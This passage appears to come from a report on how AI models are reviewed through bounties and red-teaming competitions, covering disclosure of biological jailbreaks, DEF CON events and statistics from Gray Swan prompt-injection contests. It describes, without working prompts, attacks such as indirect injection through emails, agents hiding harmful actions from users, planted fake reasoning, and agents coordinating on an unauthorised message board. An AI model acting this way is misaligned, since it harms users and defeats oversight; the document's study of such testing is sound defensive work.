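2. Compute c = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two strings.
3. Publish c, or send it to the organiser, on a known date.
4. Reveal r and m later, so that anyone who recomputes the hash can confirm that the report existed on that date.

Without the random string, someone could guess a short report, hash the guess and check for a match. The method costs almost nothing, but it proves only that the report existed, not that the finding is valid, and can't force a sponsor to pay. A reviewer could also commit to 50 guesses and reveal only the one that turned out right. Most bounties rely on the organiser to record when each private report arrived, which works as long as both sides trust the organiser.

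After submission, the NDA usually gives the sponsor control of the finding. Participants in Anthropic's current programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not disclose any jailbreak, even a resolved one, or describe the filters or the models under test. Anthropic has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but the same rule prevents participants from saying publicly that a fix has failed. In December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's complaint that a jailbreak Anthropic had marked as resolved still worked, and that the company hadn't answered his messages.

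Organisers can also use hashes to keep test questions secret from the developer. A developer that knows the questions in advance can train its model to handle them while leaving it unsafe on similar ones. Cruz and Aji propose an "LLM Olympiad", a sealed exam meant to prevent this. Outsiders submit tasks, a small committee selects them, and the organisers publish a hash of the encrypted set. Developers commit to a model version before seeing any task. The organisers run every model with the same software, then release the tasks and scoring code so that anyone can check the set against the hash and repeat the scoring. If the organisers discover a scoring error, they must disclose it and rerun every entry.

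Cruz and Aji cite some good evidence that known tests mislead. When other researchers wrote fresh problems in the style of a popular set of school mathematics questions, accuracy fell by up to 13% for some families of models. Another study found that a developer had tried as many as 27 private variants on a public leaderboard before releasing one. But nobody has run the Olympiad, and it is meant to compare abilities, not find safety flaws. Results on a small set of tasks may also reflect the committee's taste more than they reflect the models. The Olympiad's most useful feature for community review is probably that the developer commits to a final version of its model before learning what the reviewers will try.

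### Knowledge that is dangerous to spread

In ordinary software security, the details of a flaw can usually be published with little harm once the developer has fixed it and users have installed the fix. This works less well for a model that gives out dangerous biological information, because the information is still dangerous after the developer blocks one way of getting it. The jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, or on older ones that people have already downloaded.

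It may therefore be enough to delay publishing the method until every affected developer has had time to respond, but the answer should stay secret indefinitely. Cruz and Aji want to publish everything after the exam except security-sensitive tasks, for which they suggest delaying release or removing the parts an attacker could copy. The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't repeat the test and have to trust whoever can.

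Another option is to limit who takes part. Besides its public competitions, Gray Swan runs private ones for frontier developers, sometimes with unguarded models. Participants are vetted and sign NDAs. This lets the developer offer more access, but it also loses some of the unexpected talent that helps make a crowd useful. The top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom screening by affiliation and experience could easily have excluded.

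### Private bounties for biological risk

OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly used vetted rounds to test for biological risk. In most of these rounds, participants look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of questions. This focus is reasonable because a person planning an attack would need many answers.

| Programme | Target | Task | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
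| OpenAI, from July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Answers to ten biological and chemical questions with one prompt | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, from September 2025 | GPT-5 | The same | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April to July 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | Answers to five biological questions with one prompt | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| OpenAI, from July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | A universal jailbreak against a set biological challenge | $50,000 |
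| Anthropic, ongoing in 2026 | The filters on its latest model | A universal jailbreak that reveals detailed answers to a private set of biological questions | $35,000 |

For its ChatGPT agent round, OpenAI invited a vetted list of biological red-teamers and considered applications from others. The NDA covered all prompts, outputs, findings and messages. The GPT-5 round and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* kept these conditions. The ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 rounds, both held in 2025, also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several prompts. The GPT-5.5 rules list only smaller, discretionary awards for partial success.

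In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward. It didn't say in its announcement whether anyone had won before, and it doesn't seem to have published how many people took part in any round, how long they spent or how far they got. The higher reward doesn't show whether anyone had won, since OpenAI might have raised it because nobody was succeeding or because somebody had. These rounds may well have made the models safer, but outsiders can't learn anything from them about how safe the models are.

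Anthropic has released more. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in the first bounty on the company's filters, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and none found a universal jailbreak. HackerOne reports that in the week-long public challenge of February 2025, 339 researchers logged more than 300,000 chats, and four teams shared $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks. The public challenge shows that a developer can open a review to the public even in this field if the safeguards stay on. It doesn't show that an open crowd is better than a vetted one, because the two events tested different versions of the system.

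According to HEAL Security, Anthropic says more than 1,000 hours of outside bounty testing before the launch of Claude Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak. This more recent result is difficult to compare with the earlier figures without knowing how many testers took part, what skills they had or which questions they tried.

### A jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons

When a reviewer in a private bounty finds a prompt that gets a model to answer every question in the biological set in detail, the reviewer has both a working method and some dangerous text. The first task is to stop copies from spreading. The reviewer should report through a single secure channel and shouldn't try the method on other dangerous subjects out of curiosity.

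Few people need to see both the prompt and the answers. The engineers who will fix the safeguard need the prompt but can mostly do without the answers, while a biologist judging how dangerous the answers are doesn't need the prompt. Other reviewers and most of the developer's employees need neither. Charnock and colleagues recommend this sort of separation of duties, with each person seeing only what their role requires and a log of who opened which file.

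Confirming the finding involves two judgements. The first is whether the jailbreak works, which the developer can check by rerunning it on the version under review. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company reproduces each reported jailbreak, acts to block it and tests again. To limit exposure, the developer could start with less harmful questions that trigger the same filters.

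The second judgement, whether the answers would help someone build a weapon, is harder. A model can be fluent and wrong, so an expert has to read the answers. But the expert may be less accurate than the model. With its biological filters off, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a virology test for which SecureBio gives an expert baseline of 21.6%. Several specialists would probably have to check different parts of a plan, and even they couldn't safely test whether the whole plan works.

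The developer shouldn't be the only one to confirm the finding, because it has an interest in calling the answers harmless. An evaluator that already has deep access and secure facilities would give the best second opinion. SecureBio is one candidate for OpenAI's models. The British and American government institutes are also candidates, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already given them access to several versions of their filters and non-public details of how the filters work.

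A dispute over cyber risk shows the problem with letting too few outside experts read a confidential report. In June 2026, the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly because of a confidential report of a jailbreak. Techzine's *Fix this code* reports that Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who says she was the only outside expert to read the report, denied that any jailbreak had occurred. More than a hundred security experts called on the government to lift the ban. Nearly all of them presumably relied on her account, while supporters of the ban had to rely on the government's. If three independent experts had read the report and published a joint verdict, the public would have had much better grounds for taking a side.

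When Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5, it also published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* lists five levels, based on how much ability an attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could discover the method. The scale is for cyber risks, but a biological version would let a developer publish a rating while keeping the evidence behind it confidential.

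The public report on the biological jailbreak could name the model version and safeguard settings and state that one prompt obtained detailed answers to the whole question set. It could also say who confirmed this, how severe they judged it to be, and whether the attack still worked after the fix. It should omit the prompt, the questions, the answers and any description precise enough to help someone else find the prompt faster. SecureBio's public summary comes close to this standard. It gives the refusal rates before and after OpenAI's change and explains why the missing layer mattered, without reproducing the requests. The developer could also publish a hash of the full confidential report, so that a later inquiry could verify that nobody had altered it.

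Ideally, publication would wait until the developer has fixed the flaw and other companies have checked their own models for it. The developer would have to warn those companies, because a reviewer bound by terms like Anthropic's needs permission to do so.

If the developer can't find a fix, waiting to disclose the flaw becomes harder to defend. Attackers who saw an announcement would know that a search is worth their time, but silence would leave customers and regulators relying on a safeguard that doesn't work. It seems most sensible for the developer to inform the government and the outside evaluator immediately, restrict the model if the danger is serious enough, and set a date for telling the public that the flaw exists, whether or not it has been fixed. Anthropic's published terms contain no such deadline.

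## Open participation: who reviews and whom they represent

Keeping a model's details secret limits who can review it, so a review that its organiser calls open may still shut many people out. "Open" has at least three meanings:

- Open entry means that anyone may take part.
- Open qualification means that anyone may apply, but the organiser admits only people who pass some form of vetting.
- Representation means that the reviewers include the people whom the system will affect, or people who can speak for them.

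A review can be open in one of these senses and closed in another. OpenAI's first biological bounty considered applications from outsiders, but only vetted people could see the task, and the group did not have to resemble the public. Anyone could enter a public competition to test the customer-service agent in the invented example, but people who spend weeks attacking AI agents for prizes are probably much more technical than the average customer of an online shop. The organiser could instead invite 50 customers, including some who speak little English. This group would represent the affected public far better, but might find very few prompt injections. The review would also be closed to everyone else.

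### The DEF CON events

The best-known experiment with open entry took place at the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2023, after the White House had announced that leading developers would let the public attack their models there. About 2,200 people took part for 50 minutes each, or roughly 1,800 hours in total. In the first bounty on Anthropic's filters, 183 people spent at least 3,000 hours, or about 16 hours each, which is long enough to learn how a system reacts and refine an attack. In 50 minutes, most people can try only a few obvious ideas, so the DEF CON event was probably better at teaching the public about language models than at finding difficult flaws.

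Open entry didn't make the crowd representative either. Reviewers had to get to Las Vegas, and they had to know about the event. One student said afterwards that many people in the Black community had never heard of it.

The 2024 event set a different task. According to the winner's account for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, participants received a model card for the language model OLMo. A model card is a document that describes what a model can do and where it falls short. According to OLMo's card, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, so a single bad answer would not contradict the card. Participants had to show that the model misbehaved more often than the card indicated, or in a way that the card didn't cover.

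On the second day, the organisers added a harder tier that required hundreds of samples. They also started requiring submissions in English, because the judges had trouble grading text in languages such as Japanese and Korean. The winner's first jailbreak had used both languages. Anyone could still enter, but someone who found that the safeguards failed in Korean would have struggled to get credit. This is a serious restriction, since a model's safeguards may well be weakest in languages that the judges can't read.

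The winning report showed that OLMo would give legal advice and summarise laws that didn't exist. In response, the organisers added a warning about professional advice to the model card. The winner attributed the win to general knowledge of language models and a sense of which mistakes could hurt people, and concluded that safety evaluations need subject-matter experts, such as lawyers to test legal advice.

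### How a few people produce most of the results

Even when anyone can enter a competition, a small group may do most of the work. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a Gray Swan competition from late 2025 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attacks succeeded. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. They averaged roughly 150 successful attacks each, compared with two or three for everyone else.

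The researchers also searched for "universal" attacks, meaning nearly identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five clusters of them. The most widely effective cluster came from one person, whose template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the models. The next three also came from one person each, while nine people contributed to the fifth. If those four people had not taken part, the organisers might have missed some of the most important results.

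However, the researchers grouped attacks by similarity of wording. People tend to reuse their own phrases, so the attacks in a cluster will often come from one author, even if others had the same idea and worded it differently. The 88% figure is the stronger evidence of concentration.

The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly a crowd searched. Organisers should also publish how many hours people spent and what share of the valid findings came from the top ten participants.

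The supply of strong reviewers may be shrinking. Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn in October 2026 that fewer people were now able and willing to red-team frontier models. In 2024, contestants mostly had to trick a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer. Setting up an indirect prompt injection against an agent takes much more technical skill. Gray Swan's community on the chat platform Discord has about 15,000 members. That number hasn't fallen, but Fredrikson said it would have if the company hadn't worked hard to keep people engaged.

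Entry figures neither confirm nor refute this, because the competitions differed in difficulty and prizes. Gray Swan (2024) counted 631 participants in its first competition. Thousands entered its later contest with the UK's AI Security Institute, and 464 took part in a contest in late 2025. When Fredrikson made the remark, he was also promoting a new version of the platform with beginner challenges and training certificates. Still, he is in a good position to know. He does think an undergraduate from a non-technical subject could become fairly competent without years of experience.

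### When a varied crowd finds more

Extra reviewers help most when they try different things. Suppose any one approach has a 5% chance of exposing a particular flaw in the customer-service agent. If 100 reviewers take 100 unrelated approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. If they use only ten approaches, and repeating an approach adds nothing, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In practice, repeating an approach adds something because a model may respond differently the next time, but it adds much less than a new approach would.

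Reviewers of AI models have many ideas in common. Dziemian and colleagues note that contestants may have arrived at similar attacks because they knew the same published techniques. The researchers used AI models to help sort the attempts into 27 strategies, assigning about four to each attempt. In about half of all attempts, contestants claimed there was a legitimate reason for the harmful action. Only 1,550 attempts, or about 0.6%, used languages other than English or switched between languages.

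The contestants may have had good reason to neglect other languages, since attempts in those languages succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with about 3% for attempts overall. But there were only 1,550 such attempts, or about three for each combination of the 13 models and 41 scenarios, and it isn't clear how many came from fluent speakers. For a product that will be sold in Indonesia, 40 reviewers who speak Indonesian would probably add more than another 400 from the usual forums.

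### Skill and the democratic case for participation

Variety among reviewers is useful to a developer because it exposes more flaws. Some advocates of public participation instead want the public to have a say in what counts as a flaw.

The underlying disagreement is about a century old. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued that modern life had become too complicated for ordinary citizens to hold an informed opinion on every public question, and he wanted experts to do most of the governing. The philosopher John Dewey thought that experts who never hear what the public needs end up governing in the interests of a few. A version of Dewey's argument for AI might run as follows:

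1. Whether a model's behaviour is acceptable depends partly on values, and not only on technical facts.
2. A few companies build the models, while a much larger number of people live with the consequences.
3. Those people know about harms that the companies' staff may never encounter.
4. Therefore, the public should help to decide how the models may behave.

A February 2024 event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, combined red teaming with exploration of how AI might affect important areas of Black life. It emphasised collaboration over attack, and participants could raise concerns that might not fit any category in a prize competition.

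One participant at the event thought most people in the room were close to complete beginners and that the material could overwhelm them. Public events can also benefit developers more than the public. A student who took part in community red teaming worried that companies were gaining valuable data and good publicity from people who didn't realise what they were giving away.

The opposing view is that only skill matters. A real attacker doesn't represent anybody and may need just one method that works, so a sponsor should look for the best attackers, whoever they are. One organiser of a community event thought that the public has no interest in the details of how AI is built and just wants protection. The Gray Swan figures support choosing reviewers for skill when testing for prompt injection. If 50 people can produce 88% of the successes, adding a representative sample of the public would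 hardly change the total.

The skill argument seems right for finding flaws that everyone would recognise. If the customer-service agent sends one customer's address to another, it doesn't matter who discovers it. The argument is much weaker when people disagree about whether something is a flaw. A talented jailbreaker, for example, isn't especially qualified to judge whether a joke demeans a religious minority.

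Dewey thought inquiry was a job for experts. He asked only that the public be able to judge how the results bore on its own concerns. By that reasoning, it is most important to include affected people among those who set a review's scope and judge its findings. Letting anyone search for flaws gives them neither role. It also doesn't settle whose views should count, because there are many publics with conflicting interests.

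### AI systems as reviewers

Organisers also have to decide whether to allow automated reviewers. AI workflows already compete in smart-contract contests, and several studies have compared automated and human attackers of AI models.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) held a contest with more than 500 participants and ran an automated search for attacks on 29 of the same scenarios. The search used a language model to repeatedly rewrite earlier attacks in response to feedback, with up to 800 queries to the target per scenario. It succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. Only three people attempted every scenario. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

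The software was therefore about as good as a strong individual, but not as good as the crowd. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the software, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario while the software ran only once. It also disadvantaged the individuals, who didn't put the same effort into every scenario.

Automated attackers have since improved. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a model that learned to attack by playing against other models that were learning to resist it. OpenAI tested it on a replica of Gray Swan's late-2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

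This is strong evidence that GPT-Red is better than a typical contestant, but not that it is better than a whole crowd. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), compares average attack success rates, so the 13% is probably an average for human attacks, not the share of scenarios that at least one person solved. The difference can be large, as Nasr and colleagues' crowd reached 100% while its best all-round member reached 75%. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find new scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

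Groups other than large developers can also build such tools. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to attack recent frontier models on which earlier automated methods had scored zero. Gray Swan's *Latest News* also reports that purpose-built AI agents can outperform most human professionals at penetration testing (breaking into computer systems with permission). Penetration testing differs from testing a model's behaviour, but many of the same people might enter contests in both.

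It is less clear that automated attackers add variety. OpenAI said earlier ones often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in their search. GPT-Red independently found one effective technique, planting text that the target mistakes for its own reasoning. But other researchers found it around the same time, and Gray Swan's contestants used the same general idea, which had a higher success rate than any other strategy on the list.

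Training can even reduce variety. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a small attacker model with a reward for success and nothing else. Tava then measured how much its attacks on the same task differed from one another, as a fraction of the difference before training:

diversity retained = average distance between attacks after training ÷ average distance before training

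After 12 iterations against a fixed target, the attacker had kept only about 50% of its original diversity. Against a target that was also learning, it had kept 89%, but this only delayed the narrowing. The narrowing probably happened because successful attacks resembled one another more than attacks in general did, so rewarding them steered the attacker towards variants of what had already worked.

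Tava used small models and ran each condition only once. However, Wallace and colleagues also found that their attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against a single opponent. Training against many different opponents helped. Similarly, if most entrants in a competition use the same automated attacker, hundreds of accounts could provide little more variety than one reviewer.

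People working with AI may do better than either alone. Gray Swan set up a cybersecurity competition to compare such teams with solo approaches and promised to publish the combined findings, but no results appear to be public yet.

For a 2025 event at DEF CON, Gray Swan banned scripts, bots and automated tools. Its 2026 rule instead requires a person to direct each agent under test. This seems to be mainly about safety, since Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. An agent with tools could break out of the test environment or attack something outside the scope. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined such a case, the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated for days on an unauthorised message board. An attentive person has some chance of stopping an agent early, and the organiser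 has someone to hold responsible.

The same reasoning applies to agents that reviewers use as attackers. Requiring a person to direct each agent would also limit how many AI-written findings judges have to read. But criminals won't follow such a rule. If they are likely to attack a product with thousands of unsupervised agents, someone should test it that way before release. A sealed environment run by the developer or a hired auditor is safer for this than a public competition.

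## Competitions and what their results measure

Competition organisers usually summarise the large number of attempts, made by people or programs, as an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. This rate is not a straightforward measure of safety because it depends heavily on what the organiser counts as a success and as an attempt.

Two competitions that Gray Swan ran in 2025 show that such rates are fairly good evidence that one model resists a given kind of attack better than another. The rates are much weaker evidence of how often real attacks would succeed, and almost no evidence of how many different flaws a model has.

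### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

Gray Swan ran a contest with the UK's AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Their paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), describes 44 scenarios and 22 models. Each scenario gave an agent a job, simulated tools and a policy, and gave the attacker a goal. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the attacker had to obtain somebody else's record. In another, the attacker had to get a pharmaceutical sales agent to sell insulin at ten times the legal maximum.

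Gray Swan's rules page, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, explains how people took part. New scenarios and models appeared in four waves. Contestants picked a scenario and a model, without knowing which company had made the model, and wrote their attacks by hand. They saw the agent's response immediately and could try again. When they thought an attack had worked, they submitted it to automated judges and could appeal a rejection. They had to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the contest.

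On the main leaderboards, each participant could score only one success for each combination of model and scenario. The top five participants tied on 924 successes, probably because they had succeeded on every combination.

Almost 2,000 contestants made about 1.8 million attempts to break the models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Contestants broke every model in every scenario. Gray Swan published an attack success rate for each model, ranging from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

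### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The second contest took place over three weeks in late 2025, with a $40,000 prize pool and 13 models. It covered only indirect prompt injection and added a second condition for success. The agent had to take the harmful action and then give the user a final answer with no sign that anything had gone wrong. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker, who controls the text of a marketing email, has to make the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

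Dziemian and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. The contestant sees the conversation so far and the exact harmful action that the agent must take.
2. The contestant writes text for the one place that the attacker controls, such as an email or a comment in a file.
3. The agent reads the text and acts. Each of these interactions is a "chat", or attempt.
4. If the result looks promising, the contestant asks for a verdict. This makes the attempt a "submission".
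5. In most scenarios, a program checks whether the agent took the harmful action and a language model checks whether the final answer concealed it.

A trial round had four scenarios and the two main waves had 37. After removing exact duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures are now more useful for judging the method than for choosing a product.

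### What counts as an attempt

The same 8,648 successes produce very different rates:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per chat | 8,648 ÷ 271,588 | 3.2% |
| Successes per submission | 8,648 ÷ 67,634 | 12.8% |
| Scenarios in which anyone broke Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 ÷ 37 | 35.1% |
| Scenarios in which anyone broke Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 ÷ 37 | 100% |

The rate per submission is four times the rate per chat because contestants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, and they left out most of their failures. The rate per chat is therefore the better estimate of how often an attempt works. The rate per submission partly measures how well contestants judge their own attempts.

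This probably explains a discrepancy in the paper on the earlier contest. Gray Swan's table for that contest adds up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats, or about 3.5%. The paper also breaks down results by type of attack, with an overall success rate of 12.7%. That can't be an average of the rates for individual models, because none was above 6.5%. The paper doesn't give the denominator for the breakdown, but the number of submissions would fit. A rate of 12.7% implies about 490,000 submissions, or 27% of chats, which is close to the 25% in the later contest.

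The same breakdown gives a success rate of 27.1% for indirect prompt injection and 5.7% for direct attacks. If the denominator is submissions rather than all attempts, these figures exaggerate how often either kind of attack works. Indirect attacks may still have been much more effective, but part of the gap could be because contestants were more selective about which indirect attacks they submitted.

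Rounding adds to the confusion. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the contest, cites more than 2 million attempts, 60,000 violations and one violation in every 25 chats, while the published table works out at one in 29. The difference is small, but comparisons between contests should use the published counts.

### What counts as a success

The requirement for concealment also lowers the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer met the other criteria in about 53% of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its final answer met the other criteria 23.7% of the time. Dividing its published rate of 0.5% by 23.7% suggests that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. This estimate is inexact because a few scenarios used a single judge.

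Concealment matters if the user could still stop or reverse the damage. A user who learns that an assistant has wrongly marked an email as read can still open it. But when the customer-service agent in the invented example sends one customer's address to another, it leaks data whether or not it mentions this afterwards. Its developer should count both disclosed and concealed leaks, and would get a rate several times higher than under the contest's rule.

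### What 0.5% means for a persistent attacker

Even at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, someone who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

The attempts in the contest were clearly not independent, however. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario if contestants spread them evenly. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, each scenario would have had about an 80% chance of producing at least one success, and contestants should have broken the model in around 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke it in 13. Uneven effort may explain some of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

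The 63% figure is therefore too low for some scenarios and too high for others. If all of the roughly 60 successes against Opus came from 13 scenarios with 324 attempts each, the success rate in those scenarios was about 1.4%, and an attacker making 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 94% of the time. In the other 24 scenarios, 200 more attempts might well have all failed. A customer deciding whether to trust an agent with a particular job needs the result for that job rather than the average.

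Organisers should therefore report both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on Reflection AI's first open-weight model, gives both. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan had up to 200 attempts at each scenario. In areas such as cyberattacks and indirect prompt injection, individual attempts rarely worked, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios. A reader who saw only the rate per attempt would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance to attack.

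The share of broken scenarios stops distinguishing between models once attackers are good enough. In the spring 2025 contest, it was 100% for all 22 models. When the organisers later replayed a selection of 4,700 attacks from that contest, a single query broke models in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. After ten queries, most models were close to 100%. Reporting results after one, ten and 100 queries, as the paper does, shows how quickly attacks break each model.

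### How far to trust the rankings

Customers and developers often care more about which model is safer than about the exact rate of successful attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the late-2025 contest, takes this view in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. It argues that the sharp differences between models can help users compare the risks of the models they might adopt.

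Several features of the Arena support its ranking. Each participant saw the models under random false names, so participants couldn't go easy on a favourite company or single out a disliked one. The model selected by default was also effectively random. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. The ranking stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated, and a gap as wide as 0.5% to 8.5% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

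Small gaps between models' success rates mean much less than large ones. In the spring contest, OpenAI's o3 came sixth with 349 successes in 13,958 chats, or 2.50%. If every attempt were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.2% to 2.8%, which includes the rates of the models in fourth, fifth, seventh and eighth place. The true uncertainty is larger, because a few people made most of the successful attacks in the later contest and probably did in this one too. If one of them finds a template that works on a particular model, they can reuse it, which raises that model's rate by much more than a single lucky attempt would.

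o3 also joined late, which could have distorted its score in either direction. The paper warns that this may have inflated o3's success rate, presumably because contestants had already spent weeks perfecting their attacks on other models. But they also had less time to find weaknesses specific to o3. GPT-5.1 had the same problem in the Arena, where it appeared only in the second wave.

Effort also varied between models. In the spring contest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning received 118,905 attempts, while Llama 3.1 405B received 57,382. The scoring rule may have caused this, since people who had broken Llama, the weaker model, had little reason to keep attacking it. In the Arena, however, Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, while the average model received nearly 21,000. Contestants may have given up on it, in which case its weaknesses may be somewhat greater than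 its score suggests.

The models in the Arena weren't all tested in the same way either. Three couldn't process images, so they skipped the eight scenarios in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots. Gemini 2.5 Pro did particularly badly on those scenarios, where attacks against it succeeded 16.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% in scenarios where it called tools directly. Without them it would still have come last, but by a much smaller margin. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning for most models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

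Anthropic, one of the sponsors, proposed the Arena and advised on its design, and attacks on its models had the lowest success rates. Three other sponsors, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, also helped to design scenarios. The models' names were hidden, so it is hard to see how a sponsor could have steered attackers away from its own model. But a developer that helps choose the scenarios knows what kinds of attack to train against. An organiser could reduce this advantage by keeping some scenarios secret from every sponsor until the contest begins.

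### Why real attacks may succeed less often

The absolute rates generalise less well to real products than the rankings do. Before writing their text, contestants in the Arena saw the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause. A criminal who posts a malicious web page usually doesn't know what the agent's user has asked for, which tools the agent has or what its earlier messages said. The organisers also asked companies to turn off any filters outside the model.

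Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That seems reasonable for the crowd and models they tested, but the bound isn't strict. More skilled attackers might have succeeded more often, and an attacker who can continue over several turns might succeed where a single message fails.

The software around a model can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. Reflection AI tested several models on a set of agent tasks with and without a short policy that told the agent to ignore instructions in the material it reads. Attacks on a model called Inkling 1T succeeded 43.4% of the time without the policy and 1.1% of the time with it. Every attack used the same fixed template, so a crowd that could adapt its attacks would probably have succeeded much more often. Still, a contest on bare models could give a badly wrong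 estimate of the risk from a product that uses one of them.

### Attacks that work on several models

An organiser can partly correct for uneven effort by running the same attacks on every model. After the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The ranking mostly held, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come last by a wide margin in the contest, had a lower attack success rate (45%) than Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

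This test has its own bias, because most of its attacks are ones that beat weak models. The organisers had up to nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario, including 344 that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 that beat Claude Opus 4.5. Strong models may therefore do better on this test than they would against attacks written for them.

Attacks transferred much better in some directions than in others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. The pattern was similar in the spring contest, where models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses.

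A plausible explanation is that attacks that beat a well-defended model exploit something basic about how language models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models often rely on simple tricks that fail on stronger models. Contestants could also have adapted an attack from one model to another, which would make attacks seem to transfer more easily than they do.

A sponsor may therefore learn more about the whole industry from a competition on a well-defended model than from one on a weak model. Companies also shouldn't assume that switching models will protect them. If the customer-service agent moves to a different model after a review, its developer should at least retest every valid finding on the new version.

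Replaying old attacks is less useful for measuring progress. Of the attacks collected in the contest, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't taken part, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 13% of the collection was first made against Gemini 2.5 Pro, too little to explain the whole gap, so the newer model is probably more robust. But nobody had tried to adapt these attacks to it, and new attackers might find other weaknesses within hours.

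An attack that succeeds once against a model may fail when repeated. For the stronger models, at least half of the replayed attacks succeeded again against the same model, but many failed. Because the contest normally tested each attack only once per model, its results include some lucky successes and must also have missed attacks that would have worked on a second try.

### Why the number of successes kept rising

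Dziemian and colleagues plotted the cumulative number of successes against the number of attempts for each model. The lines were nearly straight, so the crowd was succeeding at about the same rate at the end of the contest as at the beginning, even against the strongest models.

The line did not flatten out, which shows that the models were no harder to break by the end of the contest. This was to be expected, since nobody repaired them while it ran. A flattening line would have suggested that attackers were running out of ideas, though they could also have been losing interest.

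But the straight lines don't show that the crowd was still finding new flaws. Suppose one reviewer finds a trick that makes the customer-service agent issue an improper refund 10% of the time, and uses it 1,000 times with slightly different wording. That would produce about 100 successes and a steady line from a single flaw. The organisers of the Arena removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, so an attack that differed by one character counted as new.

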